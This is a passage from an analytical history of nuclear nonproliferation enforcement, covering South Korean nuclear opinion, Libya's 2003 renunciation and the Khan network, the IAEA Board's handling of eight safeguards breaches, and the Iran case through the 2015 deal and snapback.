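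Most South Koreans still wanted their country to have nuclear weapons after the declaration. In the annual surveys of the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, support for a South Korean bomb rose from 56% in 2010 to 71% in 2024 and 76% in the spring of 2025, the highest in the series. A survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in December 2021 also found 71% in favour. When respondents had to choose, 67% preferred a national arsenal and only 9% preferred American nuclear weapons on Korean soil.

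The officials and experts who would have to make the decision are much less keen on a South Korean bomb. When Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington surveyed South Korean specialists in early 2024, 34% favoured one and 53% opposed it. Part of the difference probably comes from how the question is asked. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, found 60% support in 2023, but that fell below 40% once interviewers mentioned consequences such as sanctions or the loss of the American alliance.

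South Korea's official policy in 2026 remains against acquiring a bomb. In March the United States, Japan and South Korea declared themselves "steadfast" in seeking North Korea's complete denuclearisation (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States*, 2026). At the sixth meeting of the Nuclear Consultative Group on 11 June, the United States repeated its promise to defend the South with all its forces, "including nuclear". A week later President Lee Jae Myung told reporters that he had suggested to President Donald Trump a phased approach ending in denuclearisation.

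### Why they stayed

The best-supported reason that North Korea's neighbours stayed in the treaty is American protection. The timing fits, since Washington renewed or enlarged its promise of protection after the 2006 test and again after Yoon's remark, and each time the government concerned reaffirmed its restraint. An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose restraint is worth 1 a year to South Korea and a bomb is worth 2. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a penalty of about 1.05 a year is enough to keep it in the treaty. A North Korean arsenal might cut the value of restraint to 0.6 but that of a bomb only to 1.9, because a bomb gives some defence. The penalty would then have to rise to about 1.37. If an American guarantee raises the value of restraint to 0.9, a penalty of about 1.05 is enough again.

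The American security guarantee works only if allies believe it, however, and Washington has given them reasons to doubt it. In 2016 Trump, then a candidate, said that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. North Korea's missiles can now probably reach American cities, so a president who defended either ally would risk losing an American city.

Likely penalties are another reason, and the evidence for this is fairly good in South Korea's case. The country gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors that run on imported enriched uranium, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States lets the US demand material and equipment back if South Korea tests a nuclear device. Its economy also depends on exports. North Korea had little of this to lose. South Korean support for nuclear weapons falls when pollsters mention sanctions, which suggests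 that voters understand how much more their country has at stake, although a poll answer is a weak guide to what people would accept in a crisis.

A third possibility is that North Korea's bomb changed less than outsiders assumed. The North could already kill great numbers of people in Seoul with artillery, and its neighbours had 14 years to adjust between its false declaration and its first nuclear test. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify, and it fits Japan poorly, because Japan was out of range of the artillery but came within range of the missiles.

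The way governments describe North Korea has also helped keep its neighbours in the treaty. As long as governments call it a violator that must return to the treaty, they treat its bomb as a breach to be reversed, and South Korea has less cause to withdraw under Article X. Recognising North Korea as a nuclear state would weaken that position. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, has said he could return to talks if Washington respected that status, and in November 2026 Trump was eager to meet him.

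Finally, a state that could build a bomb fairly quickly has less need to build one now. Japan has been in this position for decades, and South Korea is trying to reach it. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there. SIPRI saw signs in East Asia during 2025 that nuclear weapons were becoming more important to the defence plans of states that have none. The treaty allows both submarine fuel and enrichment, so South Korea could have its own enrichment plant and comply with the treaty indefinitely. The plant would also leave it much better placed to move towards a bomb during the three months' notice that Article X requires for withdrawal.

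## Libya and the lesser cases, 1992 to 2011: how the Board graded breaches

On 19 December 2003, eleven months after North Korea said it was leaving the treaty, Libya announced that it would give up its secret nuclear programme. Libya had been a party since 1975, and its officials told the IAEA that they had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. The Board had to decide how to treat a state that had admitted breaking the treaty. Over the next seven years it judged four more breaches, which ranged from milligrams of enriched uranium to a hidden reactor.

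### What Libya bought

Libya's supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In the 1970s he had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and taken its centrifuge designs home, where he ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Later he and a circle of businessmen in Europe, Dubai, Malaysia and elsewhere sold the technology abroad. Iran and North Korea were customers too, but Libya ordered something close to a complete bomb programme:

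- 20 finished centrifuges of an early type, with parts for 200 more;
- two samples of a better type, followed by an order for 10,000;
- about 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin;
- drawings and instructions for a nuclear warhead of Chinese design.

The 10,000 more advanced centrifuges Libya ordered could have enriched enough uranium for up to ten bombs a year, but many of the parts had not arrived. Libya had assembled one test group of nine centrifuges, run it without uranium and packed it away. Libyan officials said that nobody in the country was qualified to assess the warhead documents.

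In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys approached British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. The talks with London and Washington stayed secret for nine months, and Libya kept buying nuclear equipment. In October American and British agents, who had penetrated Khan's network, tracked centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory through Dubai and onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. At Germany's request the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers but missed another, which reached Libya the following March.

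American and British specialists had visited more than ten Libyan sites by the time of the announcement, without the IAEA's knowledge. According to Findlay, London and Washington planned to fly the sensitive equipment out without involving the agency. Libya insisted on having the IAEA there, and ElBaradei warned that he would tell the Board he could no longer do his job. In January 2004 he and John Bolton, a senior American diplomat, agreed that the inspectors would measure, sample and seal everything first. Aircraft then took the documents and the most sensitive parts to Tennessee, and a ship removed the bulkier equipment in March.

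That month the Board found that Libya's past failures were noncompliance, praised it for correcting them and reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Statute doesn't mention this kind of report. Libya, with Iraq in mind, wanted to be sure that no Council member would treat a referral as grounds for an attack. The Board can't tell the Council what to do with a report, but all five permanent members sit on the Board and evidently accepted the wording. In April the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision. The IAEA kept checking until September 2008, when it concluded that the issues were "no longer outstanding".

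### Why Libya gave it up

American officials gave the invasion of Iraq much of the credit for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. The timing supports them, and Gaddafi reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he was afraid of sharing Saddam Hussein's fate. But former American officials say that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade.

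Sanctions are another possible explanation for Libya's renunciation. The UN imposed them in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, not over Libya's nuclear activities. It suspended them in 1999 and lifted them in September 2003, three months before the renunciation. Libya placed its largest orders with Khan after the suspension, which weakens the case that economic pressure stopped the programme. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) also reports that sanctions have not worked against weapons programmes already under way. However, American sanctions remained, and Libya needed foreign companies and equipment for its oil industry.

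The remaining explanations for Libya's decision to abandon its weapons programme are the programme's poor state and the prospect of normal relations with the United States, which lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters' disputes suggest. In the model of a targeted response, fear and sanctions raise the penalty, F, a failing programme lowers the gain from cheating, d, and normal relations raise the value of restraint, c. With c = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.95, deterring cheating takes a penalty of about 1.05 a year. If d falls to 1.4 because the centrifuges are still in crates, and c rises to 1.2 because American oil companies are coming back, a penalty of about 0.2 is enough. On the available evidence, the weak programme and the hope of normal relations probably made Libya willing to make a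 deal. Iraq and the seized ship affected the timing, since after October Libya could hardly keep hiding what it had.

### Closing the supply route

Khan's network evaded the treaty by working through private companies. Some were in member states, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, whose laws barely covered this trade. Khan himself was in Pakistan, which had not joined. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, accepted the pardon and named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally later that year. Khan, who had done the most to help others break the treaty, spent five years under house arrest, and his government faced almost no penalty.

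The other governments targeted the trade instead. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to refuse support to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such activity a crime, and to keep effective controls over sensitive materials, borders and exports. The Council was in effect legislating even for India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty. A committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that lack the expertise, but it cannot impose penalties. Its mandate now runs to 2032.

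President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. It grew out of an embarrassment the previous December, when the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because the sale broke no law. Governments that endorse the initiative promise to stop and search suspect cargoes where national and international law already allows it. More than 100 have done so, though China and India have not. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Bolton and others presented the interception of the BBC China as its first great success, while other American officials said the operation belonged to an older effort against Khan. In either case, the interception depended on good intelligence and the shipowner's cooperation.

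### Eight breaches, three grades

The eight breaches that UNIDIR counts up to 2020 fall into three grades.

| State | Breach | How it came to light | Board's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret enrichment and weapons work | Outside information | Noncompliance, July 1991; reported for action | Programme destroyed |
| Romania | Small plutonium experiment, 1985 | Own report | Noncompliance noted, June 1992; reported for information | Closed |
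| North Korea | False plutonium declaration, refused inspection | Inspectors | Noncompliance, April 1993; reported for action | Announced withdrawal, built weapons |
| Libya | Secret enrichment programme | Own report | Noncompliance, March 2004; reported for information | Equipment removed; closed 2008 |
| South Korea | Enrichment and plutonium experiments, 1979–2000 | Own report | "Serious concern", November 2004; not reported | Closed by 2007 |
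| Egypt | Undeclared material and laboratory work | Inspectors | Concern, early 2005; not reported | Closed 2008 |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and other work | Outside information | Noncompliance, September 2005; reported for action, February 2006 | Open |
| Syria | Undeclared reactor | Outside information | Noncompliance, June 2011; reported for action | Closed 2026 |

The Board used the word "noncompliance" in six of these cases, which is probably why other analysts count six. Romania and Libya differ from the four serious cases only in that the Board asked nothing of the Security Council.

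In May 1992, two and a half years after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's new government disclosed that scientists under his rule had secretly tested plutonium separation in a laboratory. It asked for a special inspection, and Romania is still the only one of the eight cases in which the IAEA has carried one out.

South Korea's breach came out in August 2004, as the government prepared its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, a small part of it to 77%, close to weapon grade. Inspectors then learned of a plutonium experiment in the early 1980s and an earlier test of chemical enrichment. The government said it had not known about any of this. The Board's chair called the failure to report a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant.

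Inspectors discovered Egypt's breach through scientific papers that described uranium work it had never declared, some of it 40 years old. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, blamed sloppiness and neglect. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas research centre. Egypt thought the particles had arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had not established their source when it closed the earlier questions in 2008.

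### Syria's fifteen years

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir al-Zor, in eastern Syria. The United States waited seven months before telling the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria said it was for missiles, bulldozed the site, and refused to let inspectors return after one visit in June 2008. In May 2011 the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

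The Board's finding of noncompliance passed by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half its members supported it. Some Western experts thought it set a useful precedent because the Board had acted on a best assessment when a state's obstruction made proof impossible. Russia argued that a destroyed site threatened nobody. The Security Council took no action, and in 2014 Russia tried unsuccessfully to have the Board drop the matter.

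Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. His successors gave the IAEA free access, and Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from a related site contained particles of processed uranium. In July 2026 Syria told the IAEA of another hidden site. Inspectors had to break through walls to reach the material, Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to AP. That is roughly one full load for a Yongbyon-type reactor.

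On 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The uranium stays in Syria under IAEA cameras. Britain's statement to the Board (Farrey 2026, *Syria*) defended keeping the case open all that time and asked for more information on where the material had come from. The discovery of the uranium also weakens Russia's 2011 argument, because although the reactor was gone, its fuel was still in the country and outside safeguards.

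### What leniency bought

Three of the eight states reported themselves, and the Board sent none of the three to the Council for action. If the Board had picked its four serious cases at random, the chance of leaving out all three would have been one in 14. That isn't strong evidence that the Board was more lenient toward states that reported themselves, because Romania's and South Korea's breaches were also small and old, but governments could see the pattern.

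Suppose a government hiding a breach can either confess and receive a penalty s, or stay silent and face a probability q of being caught and receiving a penalty F. It will confess only if s is less than qF. If the Board gave the same penalty in both cases, s would equal F, and a government would have no reason to confess unless it was certain to be caught. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty for confessing must be less than a fifth of the penalty for being caught.

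Leniency towards states that confess gives would-be cheaters a way out. A state can try for a bomb and, if the work goes badly, give up the programme in exchange for better relations, which is roughly what Libya did. Leniency is safest when the experiments were small or abandoned, or when the state hands over everything it has, as Libya did.

Grading breaches by severity also limited the damage from minor ones. North Korea cited the South Korean experiments as a reason to put off talks that autumn, but no government is known to have reconsidered its own decision to forgo nuclear weapons because of them. In the simple unravelling model, every breach provokes the same response, so South Korea's 200 milligrams of enriched uranium would have done as much damage to the treaty as Iraq's whole programme.

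### Were friends let off?

All four states that the Board reported for action were adversaries of the United States. Of the other four, South Korea was a US ally, Egypt was a partner, and Romania and Libya were improving their relations with Washington. A state's relations with the United States therefore explain the eight decisions as well as its cooperation with the inspectors does.

Goldschmidt, who was still in charge of safeguards when the South Korean and Egyptian cases arose, thinks that politics played a part. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), he called the Board's decisions inconsistent and said that Iran had tried to exploit the differences. He noted that South Korea had refused inspectors access to its laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and had earlier denied separating plutonium. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards official, told Findlay that the refusal was legally defensible,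 since the protocol was not yet in force, but looked suspicious. The American ambassador argued against reporting South Korea to the Council, and Seoul lobbied hard in Washington not to be classed with Iran and North Korea. The news agency IPS also reported South Korean threats to ElBaradei's re-election.

Goldschmidt proposed treating any special report on a state as a report of noncompliance, unless it said otherwise, and sending every such case to the Council. He also wanted the Board to go back and find South Korea and Egypt noncompliant. Findlay objects that an automatic rule would make Directors General slower to report and would remove the threat of a report, which he thinks got Egypt to cooperate over the uranium particles. He likens reopening settled cases to double jeopardy. But he partly agrees with Goldschmidt, because he also wants the Board to inform the Council of every breach,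 however small. That would probably have been the better course in 2004. It would have caused South Korea some embarrassment, but Iran could not have argued that the Board had treated South Korea more leniently.

In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow looked for favouritism in a much larger set of cases, about 30,000 observations of pairs of countries from 1957 to 2001. In each pair, one country had nuclear weapons or a programme to build them, and the other could have punished it. He identified the years in which the second country threatened or imposed sanctions, or considered or carried out an attack on nuclear sites.

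Kaplow scored each violator's general commitment to non-proliferation using a method that places legislators on a left-right scale from their votes. In place of votes, he used decisions to join or stay out of 22 nuclear agreements, giving more weight to those that best separated keen states from reluctant ones. Among pairs of countries with a real risk of punishment, the other country was about nine percentage points less likely to impose sanctions on a violator with a high score than on one with a low score, and about ten points less likely to consider attacking it. Kaplow's explanation is that enforcers see a good treaty record as a sign that they can persuade the violator to change course, and that its bomb would be less dangerous.

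Joining the NPT in particular had the opposite effect. Other things being equal, members that sought weapons faced four to eight times the odds of sanctions, which suggests that breaking the treaty had consequences. Having a nuclear-armed ally clearly lowered those odds in only two of the eight versions of his model, but countries were less likely to punish those that voted like them at the UN.

The data stop before the South Korean and Egyptian cases, and sanctions appear in only 0.6% of the observations. South Korea fits Kaplow's account well, since it admitted its breaches while putting the Additional Protocol into effect. Egypt's lenient treatment is harder to explain that way, because it has never accepted the protocol. The most important test has also not come up lately, since the United States last had to punish a partner for pursuing nuclear weapons in 1998, when India and Pakistan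 tested theirs (Highsmith 2023, *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*).

### After Gaddafi

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and in March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months, and rebels killed him on 20 October.

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to coax Libya into disarming, and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made much the same point that month. After its fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, North Korea cited Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi as rulers who had given up their nuclear programmes and perished. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament as a model for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang threatened to cancel its summit with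 Trump.

The argument is partly self-serving, since North Korea had tested two bombs before 2011 and Libya in 2003 was years away from having one. But Gaddafi's fate did lower the value of any similar offer. Suppose good relations are worth 1 a year to a government that gives up its programme, with a discount factor of 0.95. They are worth 20 in total if it can rely on them for ever, but about 10 if there is a 5% chance each year that the other side turns on it. Since 2011 the only government known to have disclosed a secret programme on this scale is Syria's, and the programme was the work of a regime it had overthrown.

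## Iran, 2002 to 2018: sanctions and a negotiated return to limits

Khan's network offered Iran centrifuge equipment in 1987, about ten years before it began selling to Libya. Unlike Libya, which confessed before inspectors arrived, Iran admitted its programme in stages, usually after inspectors had found evidence of the next part of it. Iran kept its enrichment plants and stayed in the treaty.

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible hidden work in Iran since the early 1990s, but this claim was specific and public enough for the agency to act on. ElBaradei did not see Natanz until February 2003, after what he called "a long list of excuses". He found a pilot centrifuge plant and a much larger commercial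 one under construction. The Arak plant was to produce heavy water for a type of reactor that makes plutonium well suited to bombs.

Iran argued that it had broken no rule by building Natanz. Its original arrangements with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. In 1992 the Board had asked every state to report plants much earlier, and according to Findlay all the others with such arrangements had agreed. Iran accepted the change in 2003. Its breaches concerned its activities with uranium.

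### What the inspectors established

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), issued that November, shows how Iran's story changed.

| What Iran first said | What it later admitted |
|---|---|
| 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride had leaked from faulty cylinders | It had used the gas to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002 |
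| It had never made uranium tetrafluoride, a step towards that gas | It had made some from uranium that it had written off as lost in processing |
| Its centrifuge programme was home-grown | It had imported parts, which it blamed for the highly enriched particles that inspectors found |
| A laboratory near Tehran was for research on lasers | The laboratory had housed a pilot plant for laser enrichment |

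Iran made the second admission only after inspectors had found the compound in waste samples. It also acknowledged that it had separated a small amount of plutonium between 1988 and 1992. It had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12.

The quantities were small. The largest undeclared import, in 1991, contained about 1.3 tonnes of natural uranium, roughly an eighth of a significant quantity. By weight alone, Iran's breaches would have ranked close to South Korea's. The IAEA was concerned because the work covered enrichment and reprocessing, and because Iran had concealed it for so long. PBS (2003) reported that Iran called the violations trivial and said decades of sanctions had forced it to hide some activities.

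In the same report, the IAEA said there was "no evidence" so far linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. The American ambassador accused the agency of dismissing facts that its own inspectors had uncovered. ElBaradei seems to have meant "proof", and the agency warned in the next sentence that it would need time to conclude that the programme was peaceful. In 2011 the IAEA judged information about Iranian work on warheads and detonators "overall, credible". In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, that this effort had not gone beyond studies, and that there was no credible sign of such work after 2009.

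### Why the Board waited

In June 2003 the United States wanted the Board to find Iran in noncompliance and refer the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei wrote of "failures" and "breaches" instead of "noncompliance", because the Statute ties noncompliance to a referral and he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. The IAEA's lawyers had told him that he was free to choose and that "breach" and "noncompliance" meant the same thing.

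The Director General avoided the word "noncompliance" in his report on Iran. He was concerned about the recent invasion of Iraq and North Korea's announced withdrawal from the treaty, and he feared that Iran would leave too if governments pressed it too hard. Australia objected that avoiding the word had let politics into a technical judgement. Findlay thinks the Director General set a good precedent, since the inspectors now report facts and the Board has to take responsibility for the verdict. Goldschmidt thinks it doesn't matter whether the Director General's report uses the word, because the Board found Libya in noncompliance based on a report that never used it.

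Britain, France and Germany gave the Board another reason to wait. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office argued that an agreed solution offered "stronger guarantees of future behaviour than an imposed solution". On 21 October 2003 the three foreign ministers went to Tehran and obtained a promise to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. The text left "suspend" undefined, and by mid-2004 Iran was making centrifuges again. A stricter agreement followed in Paris that November, on condition that the Europeans would not support a referral. Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said that Iran had used the talks to finish its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. But Iran ran almost no centrifuges in those two years, so both sides gained from the delay.

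The Paris agreement collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005. Iran restarted the Isfahan plant in August, and the Europeans drafted a resolution to send the case to the Security Council. Russia and China objected, so the version put to a vote on 24 September found Iran in noncompliance but left the "timing and content" of the referral for later. It passed by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) lists Venezuela as the one opponent and Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa among the abstainers. India, which has never joined the treaty, voted in favour. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) said the split showed "the absence of international consensus".

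Iran then widened the consensus against it by turning down a Russian offer to enrich uranium for it on Russian soil and, in January 2006, breaking the IAEA's seals at Natanz. On 4 February the Board voted for referral by 27 to three, with five abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained the previous September, as voting in favour. Cuba, Venezuela and Syria, which was secretly building its own reactor at the time, voted against. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol but stayed in the treaty, and ordinary inspections continued.

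### Six resolutions and an oil embargo

The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran in four years.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Made the suspension of enrichment compulsory, with a deadline of one month |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | First sanctions: a ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile goods, and frozen assets; extended the suspension to heavy-water projects |
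| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports, and more frozen assets |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans, wider controls on goods with civilian and military uses, and closer scrutiny of Iranian banks |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | No new measures; repeated the earlier demands |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons and on its work on nuclear-capable missiles, tighter limits on banks and shipping, and a panel of experts |

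SIPRI's *Iran UNSC Voting Record* (2016) shows that all five permanent members voted in favour in 2007 and 2010. Brazil and Turkey cast the two votes against resolution 1929. Three weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to ship 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor, and they wanted to give that arrangement a chance.

These sanctions targeted nuclear, missile and military trade, and Iran could tolerate them. It went from 164 centrifuges in one cascade in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 in late 2013. In 2009 it admitted that it was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran said it had not needed to report the site earlier because it had returned to the old 180-day rule in 2007. A safeguards agreement does not let a state make that change unilaterally, and the Board called Iran's failure to report the site earlier "inconsistent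 with" its obligations, but did not make a new finding of noncompliance.

The heavy economic damage came from American and European measures that went well beyond what Russia and China had voted for. In December 2011 the US Congress decided to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Banks could escape the penalty if their governments kept cutting purchases of Iranian oil. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian network through which banks send each other payment instructions, cut off the main Iranian banks. The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012 and stopped its companies from insuring the tankers.

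By US government estimates, Iran's exports of crude oil fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013, and its output fell from about 3.6 million to 2.7 million. At $100 a barrel, the lost exports were worth about $50 billion a year. The economy shrank by around 7% in the year to March 2013, and the currency lost more than half its value. By 2015 the US Treasury estimated that Iran had lost over $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012.

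The loss of Iranian oil barely affected the other parties to the treaty. It amounted to less than 2% of world consumption, and Saudi Arabia and American shale producers more than replaced it. China, Iran's biggest customer, objected to the American law but bought about a fifth less Iranian oil in 2012. The law made it harder for governments to leave the burden of sanctions to others, because an Asian bank had to choose between Iranian business and access to dollars, whatever its government thought of Iran's centrifuges. This worked because the United States controlled access to dollars, which everyone else needed. The Security Council votes helped by making it awkward for Russia or China to offer Iran a way around the sanctions.

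### The terms of the 2015 deal

Iran elected Rouhani president in June 2013, and in November he accepted a temporary freeze in return for some sanctions relief. On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Its main terms were these:

- Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 for ten years. Only 5,060 of them, all of the oldest type, could enrich uranium, and only at Natanz.
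- For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, the level of ordinary power-reactor fuel. It had been enriching some to nearly 20%.
- For 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. It had about 10 tonnes.
- It would disable the core of the Arak reactor, rebuild it to a design that makes little weapon-grade plutonium, and send the spent fuel abroad.
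- It would apply the Additional Protocol again. Inspectors would also watch its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25.

American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and that the deal would lengthen this to a year. A rough calculation supports the one-year figure. A significant quantity, about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, takes about 5,400 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) to make from natural uranium if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. If each of Iran's old centrifuges does 0.9 units a year, the 5,060 allowed under the deal do about 4,550. The permitted stockpile represents about 940 units of work already done, which leaves about 4,400, or just under a year's work.

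Before the deal, Iran had far more low-enriched uranium than it needed for one bomb. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the first few per cent, so bringing enough of this uranium to weapons grade would have taken only about 1,460 more units of enrichment work. The 10,000 or so centrifuges that were running could have done that in two months. If Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept the stockpile, it would have needed less than four months. The limit on the stockpile therefore did more to lengthen this time than the better-known limit on centrifuges. These estimates don't include the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

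### How snapback reversed the veto

The Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015 in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The Americans and Europeans worried that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, gets round this as follows:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
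2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, all six earlier resolutions apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day. The accuser can stop the clock by declaring the issue resolved.

Russia or China could therefore veto only the continued relief, and one determined permanent member was enough to bring the sanctions back.

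If each of the five permanent members independently has an 80% chance of wanting sanctions after a real breach, sanctions would follow 33% of the time under the ordinary rule, which needs all five to agree, and more than 99.9% of the time under snapback, which needs only one to insist. But snapback also makes mistaken punishment easier. If each member has a 5% chance of believing a false accusation, sanctions would almost never return under the ordinary rule but would return 23% of the time under snapback. In the formula from the Iraq case, the penalty needed to deter cheating still falls, from about 3.2c a year to 1.4c. Real governments vote in blocs, so the true difference is smaller.

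Snapback could only restore old UN sanctions, which had not included the American and European oil measures, and it did not apply to contracts that companies had already signed. No court or panel had to confirm the accusation that triggered it. The right to use it was due to lapse in October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany invoked it that August.

The deal also allowed Iran to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if the other parties restored their sanctions. It was therefore a reciprocal arrangement of restraint among a few states, within a treaty whose members' duties do not depend on whether other members comply.

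### Reward or repair?

Critics said the deal rewarded a violator. The Security Council had demanded a halt to enrichment in legally binding resolutions. Iran ignored them and was then allowed to enrich. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would pave Iran's way to a bomb because its main limits would expire. President Barack Obama acknowledged that by about the thirteenth year, the time Iran needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb could shrink almost to zero. The deal also did not cover Iran's missiles, and it gave Iran access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds.

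Supporters answered that the Europeans had already tried demanding zero enrichment. In the spring of 2005, when Iran had almost no centrifuges running, it offered to limit itself to about 3,000. The Europeans insisted on none, and a decade later they settled for 5,060. Iran also did not end up better off than the parties that had complied. It had lost more than $160 billion and accepted closer inspection than any other party, in exchange for a right that most governments think Article IV already gave it. The Security Council also declared in Resolution 2231 that the deal set no precedent for any other state.

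Much of the dispute is about whether a few more years of the 2012 sanctions would have made Iran give up enrichment entirely. Critics can point out that the severe sanctions had been in force for less than 18 months when Washington accepted the freeze. But Iran added centrifuges fastest while its economy was shrinking, and Asian buyers would probably not have kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil if Washington had turned down a reasonable offer. The deal looks better as a way to bring a violator back into compliance than as a warning to the next one. A government that saw only the outcome might conclude that a state gets better terms if its enrichment programme is large enough.

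### Compliance up to May 2018

The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps, including sending about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Its quarterly reports then found Iran within the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and stockpile. Iran exceeded its 130-tonne heavy water allowance twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and corrected both excesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) concludes that Iran complied, and notes that the other governments in the deal and the European Union continued to report this until July 2019.

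The IAEA confirmed that no declared material had gone missing, but described its search for undeclared material and activities as "ongoing". The deal also banned research useful for a nuclear explosive, and UNIDIR notes that inspectors had no agreed procedure for checking compliance with that ban. On 30 April 2018 Netanyahu displayed files that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The files added detail about the weapons work before 2003 and showed that Iran had kept its designs, but they were not evidence that it had exceeded the deal's limits. Eight days later President Trump made the United States, the leading member of the core of enforcers, the first state to abandon the deal, and announced that American sanctions would return.

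### What the neighbours did

No state in the region left the treaty in these years, and apart from Syria, none is known to have started a weapons programme. Syria built its reactor more because of its conflict with Israel than out of fear of Iran, its ally. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London counted at least 13 Middle Eastern countries that announced new or revived plans for civilian nuclear energy between February 2006 and January 2007, but most of those plans made little progress.

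The United Arab Emirates went furthest both in developing nuclear power and in reassuring others. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing but kept the right to ask for new terms if Washington gave another Middle Eastern state a better deal. Turkey, which hosts American nuclear bombs under NATO arrangements, ordered power reactors from Russia. Egypt voted to refer Iran to the Security Council in 2006 after the Europeans added a line about a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2013 its diplomats walked out of an NPT meeting to protest the lack of progress on that zone, not to protest against Iran.

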